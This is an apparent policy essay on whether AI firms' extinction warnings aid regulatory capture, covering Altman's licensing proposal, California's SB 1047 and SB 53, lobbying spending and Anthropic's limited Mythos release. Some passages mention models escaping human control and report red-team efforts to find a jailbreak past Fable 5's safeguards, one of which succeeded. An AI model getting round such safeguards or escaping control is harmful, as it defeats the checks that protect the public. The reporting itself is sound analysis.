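The larger company would gain overall if losing a few competitors were worth more than $20 million a year to it, which is a low threshold. The smaller company is realistic too, since the same licence would have cost either MiniMax or Z.ai about 31% of its annual revenue before it listed its shares.

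Altman's proposal exempted small developers, which cruder versions of this charge ignore. How much the exemption would have helped depends on the threshold. On Epoch AI's estimates, a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered GPT-5 and Grok 4 but not Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, while a threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered only Grok 4 of the three. Altman preferred a capability threshold, which is better for safety because danger depends on what a model can do, but is harder on efficient challengers. Kimi K2.5 was about as capable as GPT-5 despite its much smaller training run, so a capability test that covered one might well have covered the other.

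Developers of open-weight models would also have had trouble complying if the agency withdrew a licence, because it would expect them to switch the model off and they can't do that once they have published the weights. The exemption would therefore have protected small developers while they posed no threat to OpenAI, but might have stopped protecting them when they began to pose one. Altman may not have intended this. But when Senator Cory Booker asked him about corporate concentration, he said it had benefits as well as dangers, because the government would have fewer companies to watch. An agency that shared this view might be reluctant to issue many licences.

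The behaviour of other large companies counts against the idea of an industry plot. IBM opposed the agency. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* notes that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, did not sign the statement, though the two scientists who had shared the Turing Award with him did. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that current problems deserved full attention, which is close to what the industry's critics were saying, so either position can evidently be useful to a large company.

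Congress has not created the agency, so the licence never raised anyone's costs. OpenAI's enthusiasm also faded. In May 2025 Altman told senators that America should keep doing what had worked and avoid a silly mistake, testimony that Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. By then OpenAI had many more rivals, and a barrier to entry would have been more useful to it than in 2023. This makes it less likely that the proposal was a scheme to exclude rivals, but it also suggests that OpenAI was not deeply committed to strict regulation. The company's conduct on actual bills, such as California's, is better evidence than its support for a licensing law that Congress has not passed.

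Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that because of the danger of capture, legislatures should rarely write special laws for new technologies. He thinks judges can deal with AI case by case under existing injury, contract and fraud law. This would avoid the $20 million licence. But it might also suit the incumbents very well, because people would have to sue for themselves, after AI had harmed them, against companies that can afford better lawyers.

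### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

The best-known version of this charge is a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which said people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already posing risks. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The present harms critics cite include biased decisions, loss of privacy, misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

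In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on public opinion in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States.

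Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

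The table shows how the ratings changed after participants read the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted P-value indicates how likely such a result would be if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
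| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If stories about existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should fall. Six of the seven ratings rose, though mostly by too little to distinguish from chance. The exception came in the second experiment, where participants who read about existential risks expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in the third experiment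 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make readers forget about deepfakes, but much weaker evidence about institutions. The participants read five headlines and answered straight away, whereas critics are worried about years of coverage. Parliamentary committees also have limited time for hearings, so they find it harder than individuals do to attend to two risks at once. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that debating the distant future doesn't necessarily make people less watchful about today's harms.

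Swoboda and colleagues rely on examples to assess the effect on politicians. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The 2023 hearing also fits this pattern. Altman was there to propose licences for very powerful future systems, but senators questioned him about elections, jobs, local news, privacy, children and languages other than English.

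But a handful of examples can't show how much more attention these problems would have received without the talk of extinction. The dispute over research money is also unsettled. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers who work on present harms complain that money and influence go to those who work on extreme risks, and some of the latter deny the imbalance. The two groups support many of the same policies. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, a programme to remove bias from training data may do nothing about a model that escapes human control.

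Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, talk of extinction is too weak to push other worries aside. But extinction would also be an especially useful risk for a company to talk about if it wanted to sound responsible without provoking much public pressure.

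### The companies as indispensable experts

After Altman described his proposed agency, Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run it. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. He also offered to send senators lists of the dangerous capabilities a regulator might test for. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, predicted that the companies would "run circles around" any new agency without its own scientific expertise.

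Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction gave executives this influence. Executives have long been prominent in policy debates, including tobacco and energy executives who played risks down. People other than the heads of AI companies also gave warnings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists three Turing Award winners among the signatories, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI.

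Professors can give an opinion on whether a future model might be dangerous, but they usually don't know how OpenAI trained its latest one or what results its unpublished tests produced. Officials would depend on the developers for this information even if nobody had mentioned extinction, just as they depend on carmakers for data about engines. Warnings about extinction probably increase this dependence, because they make the information more urgent and give companies a respectable reason to keep some of it secret. An agency could reduce its dependence by hiring its own scientists and letting independent researchers examine models before release, as Marcus proposed.

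### AlgorithmWatch's case and the replies

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, published a forceful version of the whole charge in April 2026. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The executives responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research, a tactic other industries later copied. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse by exaggerating a possible future harm, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

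Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful models, but he says none of them paused. The EU was then negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. He says that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules companies had agreed to in the United States. He says she then pushed for a weaker AI Act.

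ChatGPT's release could also explain much of this sequence, since it changed what many people thought AI might soon do. The documents Perrigo obtained also show OpenAI lobbying in a much more traditional way. In 2022 it told EU officials that its products were not high risk and that its safety measures were among the best in the industry, and Perrigo's account gives no sign that it tried to frighten them. OpenAI's May 2023 post fits Kayser-Bril's argument better. It described the risks of existing systems as "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and reserved strict oversight for systems that did not yet exist.

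The fullest reply is *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, which would ruin the companies' plans. They say they and others were warning about AI years before these companies existed, and that they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI was a bad idea. They also point to people who warn without a corporate incentive, such as members of Congress and Lina Khan, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 15% when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the statement, had left Google that month so he could criticise the industry freely.

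Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI companies usually understate the danger. Altman wrote about extinction in 2015 but did not raise it before the Senate in 2023, which would be odd if his business strategy were to frighten senators. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that finding out how a superintelligent machine would behave requires examining the technology. Whether an executive profits from a warning affects how far to trust the executive, but it is not evidence about how the machine would behave.

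These replies refute the claim that companies invented the fear of extinction to sell software, and they show that distrusting Altman is not a reason to doubt Hinton. They don't refute the claim that the fear helps the companies, since a true and sincere warning can also be profitable. In the economist Bruce Yandle's example, Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. The Baptists' sincerity didn't reduce the bootleggers' profits, and it probably helped the bans pass. Critics made the same accusation of self-interest when company leaders called for a slowdown in 2026.

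If the warnings are true, a rule that favours incumbents may still be worth having. Drug approval is expensive and favours large pharmaceutical companies, but few people would abolish it for that reason. Governments can also limit the advantage. In the illustration above, if the fee were 0.04% of revenue, the company with $50 million in sales would pay $20,000 a year instead of $20 million. The tests would still cost the same, so taxpayers or the large developers would have to pay the difference.

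## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: what large developers lobbied for

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, that legislators justified by catastrophic risk. Most of the leading developers fought SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Among them, only Anthropic formally supported the much milder SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. If the developers were warning of catastrophe to win protective regulation, they should have welcomed both bills.

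### Duties, thresholds and fines

SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent severe harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish how they try to prevent it. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written just before the final vote, describes both bills.

Under SB 1047, before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against hackers and a way to shut the whole system down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance and updated the list of models covered.

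SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or escapes control. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

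| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train | over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who has the full duties | every developer of such a model | developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Independent audit | yes | no |
| Power to block a release | yes, if the risk is unreasonable | no |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's compute cost, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

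For a training run that cost about $0.9 billion, like Grok 4's, fines under SB 1047 could have reached $90 million for a first offence and $270 million for a repeat. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The two sets of fines aren't quite comparable, because SB 1047's would have applied when a model did harm or posed an imminent danger, while SB 53's also apply to missing documents.

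### Who wanted SB 1047

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that a state law would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. This was consistent with Altman's request, but Congress was not close to passing such a law. Google and Meta also wrote against the bill, which Meta said would make anyone who released an open model liable for what others did with it.

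Investors and small firms opposed the bill, as the large developers did. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, and the start-up incubator Y Combinator organised a protest letter from more than a hundred founders. They feared that large developers would stop releasing open models for start-ups to build on. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill.

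In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. Its main request was that the bill punish developers for catastrophes instead of enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred. Legislators accepted some of the changes, and in August Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. He later told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" because precise tests written into law would soon be out of date (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). Elon Musk, who owned xAI, was the only head of a leading developer to back the bill outright.

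Newsom's veto message only partly matched the companies' case, which makes it harder to credit the veto to their lobbying. He shared their worry about innovation, but he also objected that a law confined to the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

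### How SB 53 became milder

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study the matter, and Wiener built SB 53 on their report of June 2025. Legislators then weakened the bill further. The Assembly committee is unusually frank about the reason, which was "to address opposition concerns":

| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | from 2030 | none |
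| Revenue of a "large" developer | over $100 million | over $500 million |
| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can update the definitions | the Attorney General | the Legislature, on an agency's advice |
| Whistleblower protection | employees and contractors | employees responsible for safety risks |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | public | confidential summaries for the state |

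The loss of the audits matters most, because the governor's own experts had stressed independent evaluation. The rule on reporting stolen model weights also changed. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury, or other harm on a catastrophic scale. By then the report is of little use to anyone who could have prepared for the thief to use the model.

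OpenAI, Google and Meta are not on the committee's list of registered positions, where the opposition came from trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it. OpenAI did write to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or agreed to testing by the federal government. The law grants something narrower, allowing developers to report incidents under a federal standard instead if the state finds that standard at least roughly as strict.

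Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September but said it would have preferred a federal law. In its letter to legislators, it pointed out that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did most of what the bill required. It argued that without a legal duty, competition might push developers to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures. Senator Wiener's office described the bill similarly, as turning voluntary commitments into law to create a level playing field.

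This argument is respectable, but it is also convenient for a company that already publishes risk assessments. That company would pay almost nothing extra under such a law, while a competitor that doesn't publish them would have to start. This would raise the competitor's costs, but the competitors here are companies the size of Meta and SpaceX, and the amounts are trivial compared with what any of them spends on chips.

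### What the thresholds do for small developers

A training run at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $190 million by the rental formula used for Grok 4. That is more than MiniMax spent on all its research computing in a year. The threshold therefore leaves out any developer that can't spend roughly that much on one model.

The revenue threshold helps any well-funded start-up that crosses the compute threshold before it has many customers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue can meet its duties without a compliance department. For each new model, it only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses, along with a way to contact the company. It must also report critical incidents, tell the truth about catastrophic risks and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

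SB 53's full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Even if those duties cost as much as the invented $20 million licence in the earlier illustration, which is unlikely, they would take at most 4% of such a company's revenue. The objection that regulation raises smaller rivals' costs therefore largely doesn't apply to this law. However, the full duties begin abruptly at the threshold, and affiliates' revenue counts toward it, so a small laboratory controlled by a large company isn't exempt on account of its size.

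SB 1047 had no revenue threshold. A start-up that spent all of the $200 million it had raised on one training run would have had to meet the same protocol and audit requirements as Google. But the bill's $100 million cost threshold would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. If the price of a chip-hour fell by half, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $94 million, and the bill would no longer cover it unless the state board decided otherwise.

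In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association objected to exempting small developers. They told legislators to consider a model's risk instead of its developer's size, since small firms can build dangerous models too. The governor's experts had warned against thresholds based on the developer for the same reason, and both groups gave DeepSeek as the example. But DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the law's compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so removing the revenue threshold would not have brought that model under the law.

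This letter is the closest thing in the SB 53 record to large companies asking the state to burden small ones. It probably wasn't a serious attempt to do that, because it also included requests for smaller penalties, less disclosure and 60 days to correct mistakes, and opponents of a bill often object that the bill covers too few companies.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, points out that as the frontier moves, a threshold that catches only today's leaders will eventually catch smaller firms that may be unable to comply. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) prefers regulating the whole company to regulating each model. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue threshold, and Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised its "legislative restraint", according to *Anthropic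 Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

The threshold can also exclude a leading model. GPT-5 would not count as a frontier model under California law, according to a speculative estimate by Epoch AI, although OpenAI could still be a frontier developer because of its larger training runs. The state's Department of Technology must recommend better definitions by January 2027.

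Ball's own proposal goes much further than SB 53 in sharing power with the companies. The government would license and supervise private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers do with their models. Competing certifiers might well adapt faster than a legislature. But the people harmed would lose one of their few ways to intervene, in exchange for standards they had no part in setting.

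### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and there is still little public evidence of what it has achieved. This is partly because the law exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and assessments of models in internal use from California's public records law, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish anonymised summaries, but the first are not due until January 2027.

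The frameworks are public, so outsiders can hold companies to them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

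The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI concerns a possible offence, whereas before 2026 it would have concerned only a broken promise. That is a real gain, but only the Attorney General, not the Midas Project, can sue. OpenAI also wrote the disputed rule as part of its own framework. A developer may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

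### Overriding the states, and the money behind it

While California was narrowing SB 53, the industry and its allies in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That May, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a budget bill. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) recounts that the ban failed when Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support. The Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Amodei had publicly opposed the ban as too blunt.

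President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* cites an Axios report that officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon safety and transparency bills in 2026. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a single act of Congress could end SB 53, which gives way wherever federal law overrides it.

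Much of the political spending has had the same aim. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that began in August 2025, supports candidates who favour light national rules over state laws. Its largest backers are Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta set up separate groups for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

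| Source or group | Amount | Announced or reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, raised in 2025 | $125 million | January 2026 |
| Meta's groups for state elections | $65 million | February 2026 |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | $20 million | February 2026 |

These totals date from before the main campaign season, so they understate what each side spent on the elections of November 2026. When they were compiled, Leading the Future alone had raised six times what Anthropic had given. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's counterpart to SB 53. A campaign like that can influence legislators whether or not the candidate wins, because anyone thinking of sponsoring a similar bill knows they may be targeted too.

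Some of the lobbying comes from investors in start-ups rather than from incumbents. Andreessen Horowitz is one such investor, and it says that state laws hurt start-ups most. Leading the Future, which it backs, is therefore partly a challengers' lobby. Stigler's theory would lead one to expect incumbents and challengers to disagree about regulation, but the largest developers and the investors in their would-be rivals have both largely wanted fewer binding rules.

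### What interviews and public comments show

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked policy experts how companies influence American AI regulation. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each expert saw a table of possible channels and said which mattered most at the time. These came up most often:

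| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | lobby through meetings, events and trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | fund research and supply computing power | 10 |
| Information management | withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | rely on the prestige and technical reputation of executives | 7 |
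| Media capture | influence press coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three talked about companies using policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said that AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to want regulation that kept competitors out, which is clearly no longer true. The third, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors had to match them. Critics could say something similar about Anthropic and SB 53.

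The counts reflect only what 17 well-placed interviewees noticed, so a channel of influence that is hard to see would get a low count. Wei and colleagues report that most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

Yew and Judge argue that safety techniques, even sound ones, can work as "anti-regulatory" tools, which is one kind of agenda-setting. Their best example is testing models for dangerous abilities. Developers present these tests as rigorous enough to base their own safety policies on. Yet OpenAI called the science of risk evaluation "nascent" in 2023 when it advised the US government, and Anthropic wrote during the debate on SB 1047 that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The usual remedy is more research, often funded by the companies, whose voluntary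 policies remain in place in the meantime.

Both statements can be true, because a test may be good enough to guide an engineer but still unsuitable for a statute. Amodei's fear of outdated tests was reasonable, but the same argument could be made indefinitely, since the science of testing new models will always be young. SB 53 is roughly the law one would expect if legislators accepted that argument. The Assembly committee notes that the bill sets no particular standards, so each developer supplies its own.

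Another worry is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, which scholars call information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the public comments that federal agencies must consider before making rules. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

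Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses also didn't cite themselves unusually often. 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and civil society organisations were the largest group among them. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support for information capture.

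Their study measures citations, but a company's advantage often lies in facts that nobody can cite. If OpenAI tells an agency what its unreleased model can do, the agency has no published paper to check. Tran and colleagues also couldn't measure the comments' effect, because many of the proposals have not become rules. They found that trade associations cited laws and government documents more than individual businesses did, which suggests that companies leave much of the detailed argument to their associations, as Google and Meta seem to have done in Sacramento.

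### Which kind of capture fits

The evidence that large developers lobbied for rules to protect themselves from competitors is weak. Apart from Anthropic's support for SB 53, which codified practices it already followed, the large developers spent these years trying to block, narrow or override rules that their own warnings had helped inspire. SB 53 also puts its heaviest duties on the leading developers and spares nearly everyone else.

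The evidence that companies weakened rules is much stronger, because a legislative committee recorded what it removed and why. Whether this was regulatory capture depends on whether it harmed the public. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million may have been sensible, and it helped challengers as well as the industry's lobbyists. Dropping the audits is harder to defend, because independent experts had recommended them and the change mainly benefited the companies that would have been audited.

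Without auditors, California's officials will learn about frontier models mainly from summaries that developers write under their own frameworks. Dickinson argues that regulators are most exposed to capture where technology changes quickly, industry knows far more than government and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which is true of frontier AI. Nobody has yet shown that this dependence has led to a bad decision in California. The first official summaries in January 2027 may not settle whether it has, because they will leave out the companies' names.

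## Claude Mythos Preview: a company decides who may use a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, but limited it to organisations it had chosen because it judged the model too good at hacking to sell to everyone. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had an equally good tool. California's SB 53 had then been in force for three months. The law requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment, but the developer still decides whether to release a model and who may use it before release.

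### The first fifty

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; Apple; the network equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of about $2 million for each partner and organisation, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

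All eleven launch partners are American, and several, including Amazon, Google and Broadcom, supply Anthropic or help to finance it. These companies also make products that billions of people use, so any sensible list would have included most of them even without those ties. But outsiders could not find out whether Anthropic had turned away anyone with an equally good claim to access.

Most of the money went toward use of the model, and little went directly to open-source maintainers. By June, Anthropic was saying models could already find flaws faster than people could verify, report and fix them.

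### What governments knew

Anthropic briefed the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the Bank of England, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026). Britain's AISI tested the model. In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell called the heads of major banks to an emergency meeting about the model.

The US government wanted to use the model but was wary of others having it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) describes a White House meeting with Dario Amodei on 17 April, when the administration was seeking wider access. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, was already using Mythos. The Pentagon was in a dispute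 with Anthropic, which had refused to give the military unconditional use of its software.

At the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites security and a shortage of computing power as the reasons. Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The next large expansion came only in June, after several weeks of discussions that included the government.

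The European Union had less information and no access. On 28 April a spokesman for the European Commission confirmed that it was still outside Glasswing, though he said Anthropic was engaging in good faith. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had talked to Anthropic and learned something of how the model worked but, according to The Decoder, could not test it. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, publicly urged the EU to demand access. The Next Web reports that the bank argued European banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had the model.

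Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A week later, OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to its own new model for cyber defence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported both events. At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported this on 1 June, eight weeks after the launch.

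### From chosen organisations to the public

The next day Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations if a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic and they met its security requirements. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and many were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on.

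This is a good way to ration a scarce tool, because a supplier that repairs its product protects all its customers, but it does nothing for a regional hospital that runs its own ageing software. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's 200 or so members were at most about 0.1% of that number.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards broadly. They found none, though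 AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards on hacking.

For most customers, Anthropic was now choosing which requests the model would answer instead of which organisations could use it. Some of these choices also suit its business. Anthropic justifies the block on distillation as a way to stop others from releasing similar models without safeguards, but the block also hinders competitors.

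The general release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics, and that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and that other public models could also find them.

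The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Was it hype?

Gary Marcus had warned the Senate about regulatory capture in 2023. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he quotes a sceptic who suspected the company of planting "seeds in the hype garden". The sceptic complained that Anthropic advertised a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. That complaint was fair in April, when nearly all the evidence came from Anthropic or from people it had given access.

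Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two skills an attacker needs: finding a weakness in a program and exploiting it. Exploiting a weakness means making the program do something its owner did not intend.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploitation benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Some people had thought the two models equal, partly because they had seen results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because several of the older tests were too easy to show a difference.

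The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter, which still saves a lot of human work.

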